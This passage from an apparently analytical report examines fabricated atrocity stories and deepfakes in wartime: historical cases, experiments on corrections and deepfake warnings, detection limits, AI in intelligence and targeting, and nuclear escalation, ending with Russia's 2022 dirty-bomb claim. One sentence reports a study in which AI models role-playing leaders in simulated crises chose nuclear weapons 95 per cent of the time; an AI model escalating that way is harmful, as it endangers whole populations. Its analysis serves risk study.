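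This research is of limited help in explaining atrocity stories, because elected leaders often got them from somebody else. Lord Robert Cecil said in 1917 that he had no official information about corpse factories. George H. W. Bush repeated what the Emir of Kuwait had told him, and John Howard cited *The Times* on the shredder. A leader who passes on someone else's story can blame the source if it proves false, which weakens the fear of exposure that Reiter relies on. In 1939 and 2022, authoritarian governments or their local allies staged the evidence themselves. This contrast rests on very few cases, and Schuessler concedes that nobody has properly compared democracies with autocracies.

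### What the known cases leave out

The contrast between dictatorships and democracies could easily mislead, as an American plan from the early 1960s shows. Operation Northwoods proposed killing Americans and blaming Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, to give the United States a pretext to invade, according to The Conversation's *What are false flag attacks*. The Kennedy administration rejected the plan. If no record of it had survived, staged attacks would look even more like something only dictatorships consider.

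All the fabrications in the table were exposed. One that nobody exposed would still be recorded as a real atrocity, and it might have been more effective than any in the table. Exposure also depends on who wins. The world knows how the Gleiwitz raid worked largely because Germany lost the war and Alfred Naujocks ended up in Allied custody. The known cases therefore probably understate how long a good fabrication lasts and how much it can achieve.

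These cases are no reason to doubt atrocities for which there is good evidence. Suspicion also leads to errors. For example, people have long claimed that the United States staged the sinking of its warship *Maine* in 1898, but an article in The Conversation calls the evidence for that weak. The article also argues that people believe in false flag attacks because they distrust politicians, not because such attacks are common. That may well be true, but the article gives no count of such attacks.

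Leaving out fakes that failed biases the table in the opposite direction, by making fabrication look more dangerous than it is. Every claim in the table belongs to a war, because historians and journalists look hardest at the stories told before and during wars. A forged atrocity that circulated in a tense month and led to nothing would have attracted little attention. Greenberg likewise criticizes Schuessler's book for leaving out cases where democratic institutions held a president back, such as Barack Obama's retreat from bombing Syria in September 2013.

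The table includes only a few crises with fabricated evidence, all of which ended in war. It therefore cannot show whether crises with fabricated evidence end in war more often than crises without it. Estimating how much a fabrication raises the risk of war would require counting the crises that did and did not end in war, both with and without fabricated evidence.

No published data set seems to supply all four. *War Manifestos* (Hathaway and colleagues, 2018) is the nearest thing to a collection of pretexts, with more than 350 documents in which rulers explained why they were going to war. The oldest dates from 1492, when Maximilian of Austria accused the French king of stealing his wife. Rulers wrote partly for the enemy's subjects. In the fourteenth century, Edward III of England had his reasons for fighting France fixed to church doors so that ordinary people would learn them. The collection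 is incomplete and contains only disputes in which somebody had chosen war. Hathaway and colleagues also warn that the reasons rulers gave were not necessarily their true motives.

Iakhnis (2019) describes a data set that could help with the missing comparison. It covers "near crises", confrontations that stopped short of a full international crisis, and extends a project that has collected data on crises since 1975. Researchers can use it to compare near crises with crises, and crises with wars. They would still have to search newspapers and archives for each confrontation, including forgotten ones, and record which atrocity claims circulated, when they appeared and whether they were true.

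## Experiments on fake evidence, correction and support for war

The thirteen cases cannot show how a crisis would have gone without the false story. In experiments, researchers can measure a claim's effect by choosing at random who sees it. But experiments are less realistic, because most participants are members of the public judging an invented country or person, and their answers have no consequences.

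### Atrocities and support for force

The political scientists Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks designed the best-known test, published in 2020 as *Human Rights and Public Support for War*. Participants read that a country will have its first nuclear bomb within six months. Half also read that it imprisons or tortures some citizens for their beliefs, and the other half read that it does not. All then say whether the United States should attack the country's nuclear sites.

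In September 2023 other researchers repeated this with 4,002 American adults. Support for an attack was 37.3 per cent when the country respected human rights and 47.9 per cent when it abused them. The gap was about the same whether or not the country was an American ally. Participants who read about the abuses saw a stronger moral case for attacking, but they also saw the country as more threatening, much as Lasswell had argued in 1927.

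Kreps and Maxey (2018) put more weight on morality. In the survey experiments in *Mechanisms of Morality*, humanitarian crises raised support for intervention mainly because people felt obliged to help. Some samples in this field are small. In Good Authority, researchers describe three of their own experiments on humanitarian intervention from 2014 and 2015. Two used online volunteers, 330 in one and 408 in the other.

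Real wars produce weaker effects. Kraitzman, Etienne and Albarracin (2024), in *How civilian casualty information shapes support for US involvement*, put six rounds of questions about Ukraine to a panel of 2,020 American adults. On average, 21 per cent said civilian casualties were what they heard about most in the news. People who said so in one round were slightly more inclined in the next to see the war as a fight for democracy, by about 0.07 points on a four-point scale. This link may not be causal, since people who already cared about Ukraine may have paid more attention to such news.

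To deal with that problem, Kraitzman and colleagues ran four experiments. In one, 1,200 people read an illustrated article about either Russian attacks on civilians or the war in general. Across the experiments, information about harm to civilians raised support for American involvement only when the victims came from an allied country. Involvement mostly meant military, economic and diplomatic aid, a much smaller step than going to war. The researchers also cite earlier work in which reports of foreign civilian deaths made Americans more likely to want their forces withdrawn from a war they were already fighting. A fabricated atrocity could therefore also help a government that wants an intervention to end.

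*The 'Nayirah' Effect* (2017), a conference paper named after the Kuwaiti witness, describes an experiment in which people saw pictures of a fictional victim of human rights abuse. Those who saw a light-skinned or female victim supported war most and worried less about the costs of intervening. The abstract gives no sample size, so the result deserves little weight by itself. Other experiments, run the same way in the United States, Britain and Sweden, found more support for intervention in conflicts with widespread sexual violence than in those with other kinds of violence. If that holds outside surveys, the claim of mass rape in Libya was well suited to keeping up support for the bombing.

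American polls hardly moved after the incubator testimony in 1990, although a ten-point rise like the one in the experiments would seem enough to swing a divided country. The most likely reason is that the experiments compare a country that commits abuses with one that commits none. In nearly all the historical cases, the accused were already known to be committing real crimes when the fabricated story was added. The experiments therefore measure how atrocities affect opinion, and adding a false story to true ones probably has a much smaller effect. To measure that effect, researchers would have to tell all participants about the real crimes and only some of them about the invented one.

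### Retracted reports from the Iraq war

People can keep relying on information after it has been corrected, which psychologists call the "continued influence effect". In a typical experiment, people read a story about a jewellery theft in which the police suspect a particular person, who later turns out to have an alibi. Almost everybody remembers the alibi, but many still infer that the suspect did it. They stop if the story ends with the arrest of someone else, because that gives them another explanation for the theft.

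Lewandowsky, Stritzke and colleagues, in *Memory for Fact, Fiction, and Misinformation* (2005), looked for this effect in news from a real war. Between mid-April and early May 2003, they gave a questionnaire to 872 people at universities in the United States, Australia and Germany. It listed four true events from the invasion of Iraq, four reports that the media had presented as fact and then retracted, and four events the researchers had made up. Participants rated whether they had heard of each event, whether it was true and, later in the questionnaire, whether it had been retracted.

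One of the retracted reports was an atrocity claim by Tony Blair, who said on 27 March 2003 that Iraqi forces had executed captured allied soldiers. British defence officials substantially qualified his statement the next day.

| | Germany | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 412 | 158 | 302 |
| Average belief in true events (0 to 4) | 3.02 | 3.13 | 3.02 |
| Average belief in retracted events (0 to 4) | 1.98 | 2.16 | 2.51 |
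| Wrongly remembered that weapons of mass destruction had turned up | 5% | 17% | 34% |

Among people who remembered a report and knew it had been retracted, the 50 Germans tended to disbelieve it, while the 62 Americans still tended to believe it. Among Americans generally, being sure of a retraction had almost no connection with doubting the report.

Lewandowsky and colleagues attribute the difference to suspicion. Whatever their country, people who doubted that the war was about destroying weapons of mass destruction were more willing to accept corrections. The suspicious Germans also believed true reports as firmly as the Americans did, which suggests that people can distrust the motives behind a war without rejecting every report from it.

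The study's participants were volunteers, mostly young, and not representative of their countries' populations. The researchers did not assign participants to be suspicious, so something else about the suspicious ones could explain the result. They also averaged the results for the four retracted reports, so there is no separate figure for the report about executed prisoners. But polls also found that belief in the weapons lasted. *Misinformation and the war on terror* cites surveys in which 20 to 40 per cent of Americans still believed in them up to a year after the invasion.

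### Deepfakes with warnings

A warning should work better than a retraction because it comes before people have formed a belief. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested this in three experiments. In the first two, participants watched a video in which a fictional local official in a bar appeared to admit on hidden camera to taking a bribe. Some saw a version in which slot-machine noise drowned out the confession. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. The experiments used a specific warning, which said that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", and a general one, which said only that deepfakes exist.

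The table gives the share of people who thought the person in the fake video was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Experiment | Participants | No warning | General warning | Specific warning | Confession drowned out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, November 2022 | 175 in the US | – | – | 53.3% | 12.0% |
| Bribe, April 2023 | 275 in the US | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% | 10.4% |
| Eating meat, September 2024 | 223 in the UK | 87.5% | – | 56.0% | – |

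The specific warning helped a good deal, but about half the people who received it still relied on the video. Some of them may not have believed the warning. In each of Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, however, between 45 and 54 per cent of the people who had seen a warning and agreed that the video was fake cited it as a reason for thinking the person guilty.

This is hard to interpret because the official and the influencer did not exist, and participants had almost nothing except the video to go on. Someone asked whether an invented man is guilty may reasonably accept his confession as part of the story. Clark and Lewandowsky admit that they cannot rule this out. Some conditions had fewer than 40 participants, so the exact percentages are also uncertain.

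Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, used much larger samples and a situation closer to false atrocity testimony. In each of two experiments, 1,250 people in Britain read about a hit-and-run accident. Most then watched an AI-generated witness name a local politician as the driver, and the rest saw no video. The deepfake warning again reduced belief in the politician's guilt but did not remove the effect of the accusation.

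In the second experiment, a voice introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with convictions for fraud. The introduction mattered somewhat more than the warning. But even when people heard the unfavorable introduction and also received the warning, the video's effect fell by only about half. This suggests that naming Nayirah's father in October 1990 would have made Americans trust her less without making them forget what she had described.

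Spearing and colleagues suspect that the accusation lasted because participants had no other driver to blame. The doctors who refuted the incubator story did give another explanation, the lack of nurses. A bare denial, like Germany's first one about the corpse factory, offers no alternative, so people can go on believing the original story.

Some of the damage from fake evidence remains after people stop believing it, but it may not last long. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a 2026 study in which fact-checks made people less likely to believe fake videos of politicians but did nothing to repair the politicians' reputations. The ill feeling had mostly faded within a week. A week is a short time in an election campaign, but it is longer than the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, which lasted four days.

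### Warnings that come too late

In laboratory experiments, everyone sees the warning before the video, and Spearing and colleagues kept it on screen for at least five seconds. On social media, people see the video first. Among the posts the Institute for Strategic Dialogue tracked during the India–Pakistan conflict, one got a Community Note within ten minutes, another got one after more than 20 hours, and some popular fakes never got one.

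A late note can only reach people who see the post after the note appears. The institute recorded each post's total views but not its views before the note, so the number of people who saw a fake before its note appeared is unknown. Researchers could find out by logging a post's views every few minutes until a note appears. Until then, the laboratory results are best read as an upper limit on what platform notes achieve, because many viewers see no warning and others scroll past it.

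Labels on AI-generated material can also be lost when people share it. In March 2024, someone in Sudan made a recording in which a militia leader seemed to plot with civilian politicians. The creator said openly that it was AI-generated, but other people later shared it as genuine and national television helped to spread it, according to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025). Much false material in Sudan also travels through WhatsApp groups, where fact-checkers cannot see it. Mohamed recommends tiplines, accounts to which people can forward a suspicious message and receive a fact-check, but these work only if someone doubts the message enough to forward it.

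### Whether synthetic video persuades more, and who can spot it

Research from before the current video generators is mixed on whether fake video is more persuasive than other fakes. Groh and Sankaranarayanan (2024) cite an experiment, limited to three videos, in which people found false news stories more credible as videos than in other forms. Barari, Lucas and Munger reached a different conclusion in their 2025 article, *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*. If they are right, a deepfake is no more convincing than a forged document or a false caption. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a 2025 review, observes that much of the writing on the subject speculates about harm.

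Fakes now persuade about as well as real footage, and this may be the more important change. In Clark and Lewandowsky's third experiment, 87.5 per cent of people who saw the AI-generated confession without a warning cited it as a reason for believing the woman was guilty, compared with 83.3 per cent of those who saw a real actor read the same script. The researchers made the fake from a single three-minute video of the actor telling an unrelated story.

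People are poor at telling real recordings from fake ones. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) reports a British test in which only 21.6 per cent of participants correctly picked out the deepfake from five videos. In the April 2023 bribe experiment, people who received no warning gave the real and fake videos almost the same fakeness rating, close to "impossible to say". They do better with voices. Spearing and colleagues cite a study in which people recognised artificial speech in a standard accent about 70 per cent of the time. In their own experiment, British participants found the fake witness more believable with an Indian accent than with a British one, possibly because they were worse at hearing flaws in an unfamiliar accent. That would matter in war, since atrocity testimony often comes from foreigners. Most of these tests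 used fakes that are now at least two years old, so people probably do worse with current ones.

Detection software learns the traces that particular generators leave, such as odd textures, inconsistent light or unnatural movement between frames. According to *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026), the main unsolved problem is that detectors trained on some generators do badly on others. Platforms also compress and resize every upload, which can wipe out the traces. Experts had the same difficulty with the compressed clip of the gate at Evin prison.

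Even a good detector would wrongly flag a lot of real footage, because most war footage is real. Suppose 50 of 1,000 clips are fake, and a detector catches 90 per cent of the fakes but flags 10 per cent of the real clips. It would flag 45 fakes and 95 real clips, so about two thirds of its alarms would be false. Each false alarm could give a guilty army an excuse to dismiss real evidence. For this reason, Gazis and colleagues recommend combining detectors with human forensic review and records of where a file came from.

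Many people now ask a chatbot whether an image or video is real. X's chatbot, Grok, could not keep up with the India–Pakistan fighting in May 2025. *LLMs Are Not Yet Ready for Deepfake Image Detection*, a paper by Tariq and colleagues that Mohamed cites, came out the following month. Both results are about eighteen months old, and AI models have improved a great deal since then, so neither is a good guide to what chatbots can do now. Better models could help most by tracing fakes to their originals, as people did with the Evin clip. A chatbot that only judges whether a picture looks artificial will face the same problem as other detectors.

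### Calling real evidence fake

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the liar's dividend on American adults in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). Participants learned about real political scandals, and some then read a statement in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. The denial won back some support when participants had only read about the scandal, but had little effect when they had seen it on video. Video's advantage may not last, because it presumably depends on people thinking that video is hard to fake.

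Clark and Lewandowsky also put a deepfake warning on real videos. In the bribe experiment, the false warning cut the share who thought the official guilty because of the video from 89.7 to 65.8 per cent. In the influencer experiment, it made no statistically significant difference. The general warning also made people less sure of the official's guilt when the video was real, although it didn't make them more likely to call the video a deepfake. The researchers therefore advise against general warnings.

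Some evidence comes from an actual war in Sudan, where the army, led by General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, has been fighting a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, since April 2023. Mohamed compared how X users reacted to a fake recording and to a real one that a politician had called fake.

In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter, Jonny Gould, posted what he said was a recording of al-Burhan ordering attacks on civilians and the occupation of their homes. The Sudanese fact-checking organisation Beam Reports found that it was AI-generated. Of the 106 most popular comments that Mohamed analysed, 82.1 per cent expressed distrust and 9.4 per cent trust. But few of the doubters seem to have noticed the forgery. Of the reasons they gave, 37 per cent concerned Gould himself and only 10.3 per cent concerned AI. Some commenters accepted the recording as real and defended the order, arguing,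 for example, that the buildings stood near military sites. Exposing the fake would not have changed their view of al-Burhan, because they did not think he had done anything wrong.

In the real recording, from 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol and two others made embarrassing remarks about the 2018 revolution and its leaders. Ardol said that AI had produced it. Of 105 comments, 91.4 per cent rejected his claim and 1.9 per cent accepted it. Many commenters argued that AI could not yet imitate several people talking over one another, but that argument has become much weaker since.

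In a third case, early in the war, supporters of the army spread a rumour that the paramilitary leader, Muhammad Hamdan Dagalo, was dead and that new videos of him were AI-generated. Beam Reports later surveyed 378 people who had heard the rumour and then seen a video of him. Only 52.6 per cent believed the video was real. Ardol's excuse failed because people had to trust a man they disliked in order to accept it, whereas many of them wanted to believe the rumour about Dagalo. The exiles who dismissed the Minab photograph probably had a similar motive.

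These figures describe comments, not public opinion. Mohamed chose the most popular comments under a single post in each case, left out those with swear words, and had to infer what people believed from remarks about something else. People who comment on political posts are also likely to be more partisan than those who only read them.

### From the public to the people who decide

Almost all these experiments test ordinary people in democracies, while leaders decide on war with the help of intelligence services. A fabrication can influence leaders by deceiving them directly or by changing what their voters will accept, and the experiments provide very little evidence about direct deception. A president can ask for satellite images or call the other government, while participants in the bribe experiment had no similar way to check. But no participant had to decide within hours whether to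 order a strike, as a president might.

There is more evidence about pressure from voters. In experiments, politicians and officials were more willing to choose a foreign policy when they knew the public supported it. Together with the rise of 10.6 points, this makes it plausible that a widely believed atrocity story makes it easier for leaders to choose force. However, the effect weakens at each step, because the story has to reach people, tell them something new, and still be believed when the leader decides.

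Researchers studying actual government decisions have long debated the "CNN effect", the idea that television pictures of suffering push governments into action. According to The Monkey Cage's *Did media images just change U.S. policy in Syria?* (2017), much of that research found the claims to be myths or true only within narrow limits. The article, published after a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Khan Sheikhoun, warns that governments often have political reasons to intervene besides the pictures. It adds that leaders can use images years later, as when pictures of the real atrocity at Halabja helped build public support for the wars of 1991 and 2003.

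## How cheap synthetic media changes escalation risk between AI-capable states

A fake can contribute to a use of force only if someone makes it, others spread it, officials notice it, analysts fail to reject it, and a leader decides to act, possibly under public pressure. Cheap synthetic media has made the early steps much easier. Its effect on the later steps is smaller and harder to measure, and depends partly on how AI-capable states (those that build or field advanced AI) use AI to analyse intelligence and plan attacks.

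### From a fake to a use of force

Convincing fakes now cost very little to make. *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at Northwestern University that, after a few hours of training, could make a video of a person saying things they never said. It needed a photograph of the person, a recording of their voice and 15 to 20 minutes of video of somebody else speaking. The hardware for such a system can cost $10,000 or less. By late 2024, half an hour of fake audio in a chosen person's voice cost less than $10, according to *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS. In a test for the brief, nearly 1,300 people told real media from AI-made media about as accurately as they would have by guessing.

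Price was never the main obstacle to fabricating atrocity evidence. Mistranslating a German article in 1917 cost nothing. CSIS notes that false captions and misleading edits still spread false stories so well that forgers gain relatively little from AI. AI helps most when no suitable real picture exists. A forger who wants to show a particular general confessing on a particular day, or a massacre in a named village, no longer has to find footage that fits. AI also lets more people make such forgeries, including groups that want two states to fight each other.

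Fakes can spread before anyone checks them. On 22 May 2023 an AI-made picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down the US stock market. Repetition also makes a false story look confirmed, as it did with the stories of the corpse factory and the murdered children of Vukovar. In those cases a careful editor could have traced the copies to a single origin. A forger can now make several videos of one event from different angles, along with a few eyewitness accounts, none copied from another. Checking whether sources agree is then much less useful, unless somebody knows who the sources are.

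Officials see fakes on their phones, like everyone else. *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025) notes that President Trump and many of his close advisers sometimes repost deepfakes. Pakistani leaders have also reacted to and shared AI-generated images, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026).

Some forgers approach officials directly. Muhammad Ali Baig, a researcher in Islamabad, describes how somebody imitated the voice of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, to try to get information from Rubio's counterparts. Another impostor used face-swapping software to pose as the mayor of Kyiv in video calls with the mayors of major European cities. The Emir of Kuwait could tell President Bush about the incubators in person because he was a head of state, but an impostor can now imitate a head of state's voice.

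A fake is most likely to fail when intelligence services assess it. A government can compare a video of a burning port with satellite images, intercepted messages and its own pilots' reports. But analysts also use public material. Dumbacher explains that if American sensors detected a missile attack, officials would try to verify it partly by checking foreign leaders' recent statements, social media and foreign news. A fake in any of those places could seem to confirm a false alarm with an unrelated cause.

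The public may see a fake before analysts have finished examining it. CISS, a strategic studies centre in Islamabad, argues that a deepfake can be dangerous without convincing many people, because it only has to influence first reactions and how the media frame an event. That may be true on the first day of a crisis, but governments can often wait longer than a day. India struck Pakistan 15 days after the Pahalgam massacre, which was real and caused more anger than most fakes will. Fakes may also reduce public pressure in the long run, if people become so used to them that they stop reacting to real pictures.

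There is no good evidence that a fabricated picture has ever made a national leader order an attack that would not otherwise have happened. Junior commanders may be easier to mislead, as German officers in Belgium were in 1914. A fake that reaches a patrol on a disputed border could lead the soldiers to open fire, and leaders would then have to respond to real deaths.

### AI in monitoring, planning and checking

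AI-capable states can use software to monitor social media, sort satellite images and summarise reports, but this software can take in fakes along with real material. If a program counts the accounts reporting an explosion, a forger with enough accounts can raise the count, and the summary that reaches a minister may not mention where the reports came from.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, worries more about this indirect route than about machines launching missiles. He saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. But he expects AI in neighbouring systems, such as intelligence sensors and planning tools, to influence nuclear decisions. An error in one system can spread to others, people under stress tend to trust machines too much, and leaders may not know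 that AI shaped what they are reading. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.

In 1979, somebody mistakenly loaded a training tape into a working American command computer and caused a false alarm. The Stanford researcher Herbert Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape contains the data that a real attack would produce. Only somebody who could look beyond that data would have caught the mistake. His argument assumes that everything the system received came from the tape. A system with its own connection to the radars might have detected a contradiction. Software that monitors a crisis likewise needs at least one source that a forger can't manipulate.

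AI can also speed up attacks. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI into military intelligence, beginning with software that recognises objects in images. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven had helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours. US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the war, according to AI Frontiers.

Leaders in Washington had already chosen war by then, so these figures do not show that Maven shortened their decision. But it could shorten an enemy's, because a government that expects to lose a thousand targets on the first day has a strong reason to strike before checking whether an attack is coming. Faster planning can also remove delays that used to leave time for checking. In 1990 the United States needed months to move an army to the Gulf, and investigators could have used that time to test the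 incubator story. If forces are already in range and software can list targets within hours, a leader can act while a story is still new.

Targeting software also depends on the accuracy of its records. Investigators attributed the American strike on the school in Minab to outdated data, and nobody has publicly established what part Maven played. A planted record could do the same damage as an outdated one if nobody checks the building before the strike.

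The same technology can help people check claims. In a study of commercial technology for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) list new pathways to nuclear use among the risks and greater confidence in warnings among the benefits. Investigators took four days to trace the Evin prison video to an old photograph, but software that searches for matching images could do much of that work in minutes. So whether AI makes a crisis safer depends partly on whether it speeds up checking more than attacking.

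### First illustration: how much a video should change a judgement

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a government hears of a possible massacre during a crisis and, before seeing any video, thinks there is a 10 per cent chance it happened. A real massacre yields video 80 per cent of the time. The government also needs to know how often a convincing fake would appear when there was no massacre. The table shows the results for 1,000 such crises at two possible rates of fakes.

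| Out of 1,000 crises | Fakes appear in 1% of cases without a massacre | Fakes appear in 40% of cases without a massacre |
|---|---|---|
| Massacres | 100 | 100 |
| Massacres with a real video | 80 | 80 |
| Convincing fakes with no massacre | 9 | 360 |
| Probability of a massacre, given a video | 80 out of 89, or about 90% | 80 out of 440, or about 18% |

The video may look exactly the same in both columns, but it is much weaker evidence in the second because so many similar videos are false. A leader who learned to judge footage when fakes were rare would still be about 90 per cent sure that each of the 440 videos was real, and would be wrong about 360 of them. This misplaced confidence is the main danger of cheap fakes in a crisis. But a leader who adjusts correctly will be only 18 per cent sure of each video, including the 80 real ones, so the victims of real massacres will find it harder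 to get help.

Checking can restore much of a video's lost value as evidence. Suppose investigators have a test that passes 90 per cent of real videos and 10 per cent of fakes. Of the 440 videos, 72 real ones and 36 fakes would pass, so a video that passed would have a two-in-three chance of being real. A second test of the same quality would raise that chance to about 95 per cent for videos that passed both, provided it checked something different. Two programs that examine the same pixels could make the same mistake, so investigators would do better to combine a program with a satellite image or a call to the local hospital.

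The starting probability also matters. If an army is already killing civilians, a government might reasonably start at 50 per cent, and the video would raise this to 67 per cent even if fakes were common. In most wars since 1914 in which false stories circulated, the accused really were committing crimes, so dismissing every new report would have been a mistake.

The example leaves out fakes that appear alongside a real massacre, like the AI-made picture of a funeral in Minab. Nobody has measured how often convincing fakes appear in crises, and the rate probably varies a great deal from one crisis to another.

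### Second illustration: whether a check finishes in time

Suppose the time needed to check a video follows an exponential distribution, so an unfinished check has the same chance of finishing in the next hour however long it has already taken. If checks take *m* hours on average, the probability of finishing one within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−t/m).

| Average checking time | Decision window | Probability that the check finishes in time |
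|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 6 hours | 22% |
| 6 hours | 6 hours | 63% |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 63% |
| 6 hours | 1.5 hours | 22% |
| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 8% |

The chance of finishing a check in time depends only on the ratio between how long the check takes and how long leaders have. Making checks four times faster therefore helps as much as giving leaders four times as long. If AI speeds up checking and military planning equally, the chance stays at 22 per cent.

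The situation in the last row resembles a nuclear alert. According to AI Frontiers, leaders usually have 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and choose a response, and missiles that manoeuvre around sensors could cut that to less than ten. It also describes leaders' tendency to settle on the first ideas they hear when under time pressure. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials proposed some of the most dangerous options in the first days and later dropped them.

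Real checks are less regular than this, as the uneven timing of corrections on X showed in May 2025. Checking also takes longer when there are more videos. In the first illustration, analysts would have to check 440 videos if fakes were common but only 89 if they were rare.

### The debate over nuclear risk from deepfakes

Lin emphasizes this last point in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*. An excerpt reprinted by the Genetic Literacy Project (2026) describes a flood of "plausible but false leads" that analysts have to treat as potentially meaningful. The fakes use up analysts' time even if nobody ends up believing them.

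The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) lists Lin's three hypothetical crises as one over Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that goes wrong in Europe. Drollette (2026), in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat*, summarises their dangers as distorted perceptions, contaminated intelligence and confusion about what nuclear states are trying to signal to one another. These scenarios are useful for planning, but they are not evidence of how likely such crises are. Lin also claims that synthetic content often has more impact on early assessments than traditional intelligence does. The events of May 2025 do not support this, because although ministers shared fakes, no known decision was based on one.

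Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, worries more about deception that lasts a few minutes. An American president can order the use of nuclear weapons without consulting anyone. A missile can reach its target within half an hour, and nobody can recall it. American and Russian forces are prepared to launch as soon as they detect enemy missiles. A president who had just watched a deepfake might mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack, or a Chinese exercise for an assault on an American ally.

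The deepfakes she cites had milder effects. A 2022 video showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to put down their weapons, and a 2023 deepfake led people to believe that Vladimir Putin had declared full mobilisation. Zelensky's office immediately disowned the first, and Ukraine had warned people before the war to expect something like it.

Byman and colleagues add that deepfakes could supply a pretext, for example by appearing to reveal an enemy's plan to invade. They compare this with 2017, when hackers spread fake quotations from the Emir of Qatar in plain text, which was enough for several Gulf states to begin a confrontation with his country.

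They also describe a suspected deepfake that may have been genuine. Gabon's president looked stiff and expressionless in a video address, possibly because he was ill. Critics questioned whether he could still rule, and soldiers attempted a coup. The coup attempt is one of the few known uses of force to follow a suspected deepfake, and doubt about the video may have mattered more than deception. Byman and colleagues concede that such tactics "can and often will fail".

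The sceptics have better historical evidence. Voice of America claimed that Russia made 135 nuclear threats between February 2022 and December 2024. In *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, Perkovich (2026) judges that only one deserved to be taken seriously as urgent. In nearly every other case, Western officials said they had seen no preparations to use nuclear weapons. After the ceasefire between India and Pakistan in May 2025, President Trump said he had stopped a nuclear conflict, but Perkovich cites analysts from both countries who concluded that neither had made a nuclear threat or thought that the other had.

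His cases suggest that governments pay more attention to what an enemy's nuclear forces do than to what anybody says. A forger can easily fake a speech, but faking warheads leaving storage is much harder because the forgery must also deceive people who monitor satellite images and military radio. This difficulty protects the United States better than it protects countries with fewer satellites, whose leaders have to rely more on public information.

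Human control of nuclear weapons does not help if a fake deceives the person in control. A King's College London study found that AI models playing leaders in simulated crises turned to nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. An AI Frontiers article replies that no real leader would give up such a decision, and that the Chinese and American presidents easily agreed on human control in 2024 because neither had ever considered anything else. That is a good argument against fears of a machine starting a nuclear war by itself, but the article also counts deception and shorter decision times among the real risks.

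A long record without nuclear war may also be less reassuring than it looks. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) attribute the absence of direct war between the great powers during the Cold War to constant management. Leaders had hours to decide, talked to each other and recognised each other's limits. Kempkey and colleagues think AI could weaken these protections in smaller wars that draw in great powers on opposite sides. They say their estimates cover only the direction of the effect, not its size.

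On this evidence, a deepfake is unlikely to start a nuclear war when leaders have good intelligence and days to decide. The alarming scenarios mostly involve decisions made in minutes, and there are few examples of those. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of an American attack was false. A similar false alarm, supported by matching fakes on social media, seems much more dangerous than a fake video alone.

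### Russia's "dirty bomb" allegation of October 2022

In October 2022 Russia accused Ukraine of preparing a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, and planning to blame Russia for it. Western officials feared that Russia was creating a pretext to use a nuclear weapon, or planning a staged attack. Russian forces were losing ground at the time, and about 25,000 troops risked being trapped on the west bank of the Dnipro.

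Ukrinform's *Russian media, officials spreading disinformation about Ukraine's plans to use 'dirty bomb'* traces the story to an article that the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti published at 8 a.m. on 23 October. The article's text carried the date 23 September, possibly by mistake. The table combines the day-by-day account in CSIS's *Six Days in October* with details from World Nuclear Association's *Ukraine invites IAEA inspectors to verify nuclear materials* (2022), Interfax's *IAEA inspection finds no sign of unregistered nuclear activity* and The Jerusalem Post. The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate.

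| Date in 2022 | Russia | Other governments and the IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October | State media publish the claim; the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, telephones his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts | The United States, Britain and France jointly reject it |
| 24 October | A general says Russian troops are preparing to operate in a radioactive environment | NATO's secretary general warns of a possible staged attack |
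| 25 October | Officials complain that the West is not taking the claim seriously | Biden warns Russia not to use a nuclear weapon; the IAEA is preparing inspections at Ukraine's request |
| 26 October | Putin repeats the claim and oversees a nuclear exercise; Shoigu calls China and India | India's defence minister tells Shoigu that neither side should use nuclear weapons |
| 27 October | Putin calls for IAEA inspections and says Russia has no reason to use nuclear weapons | The US defense secretary warns of a "very significant response" to nuclear use |
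| 28 October | A diplomat at the UN issues the last explicit warning | – |
| 31 October to 3 November | – | The IAEA inspects three sites |

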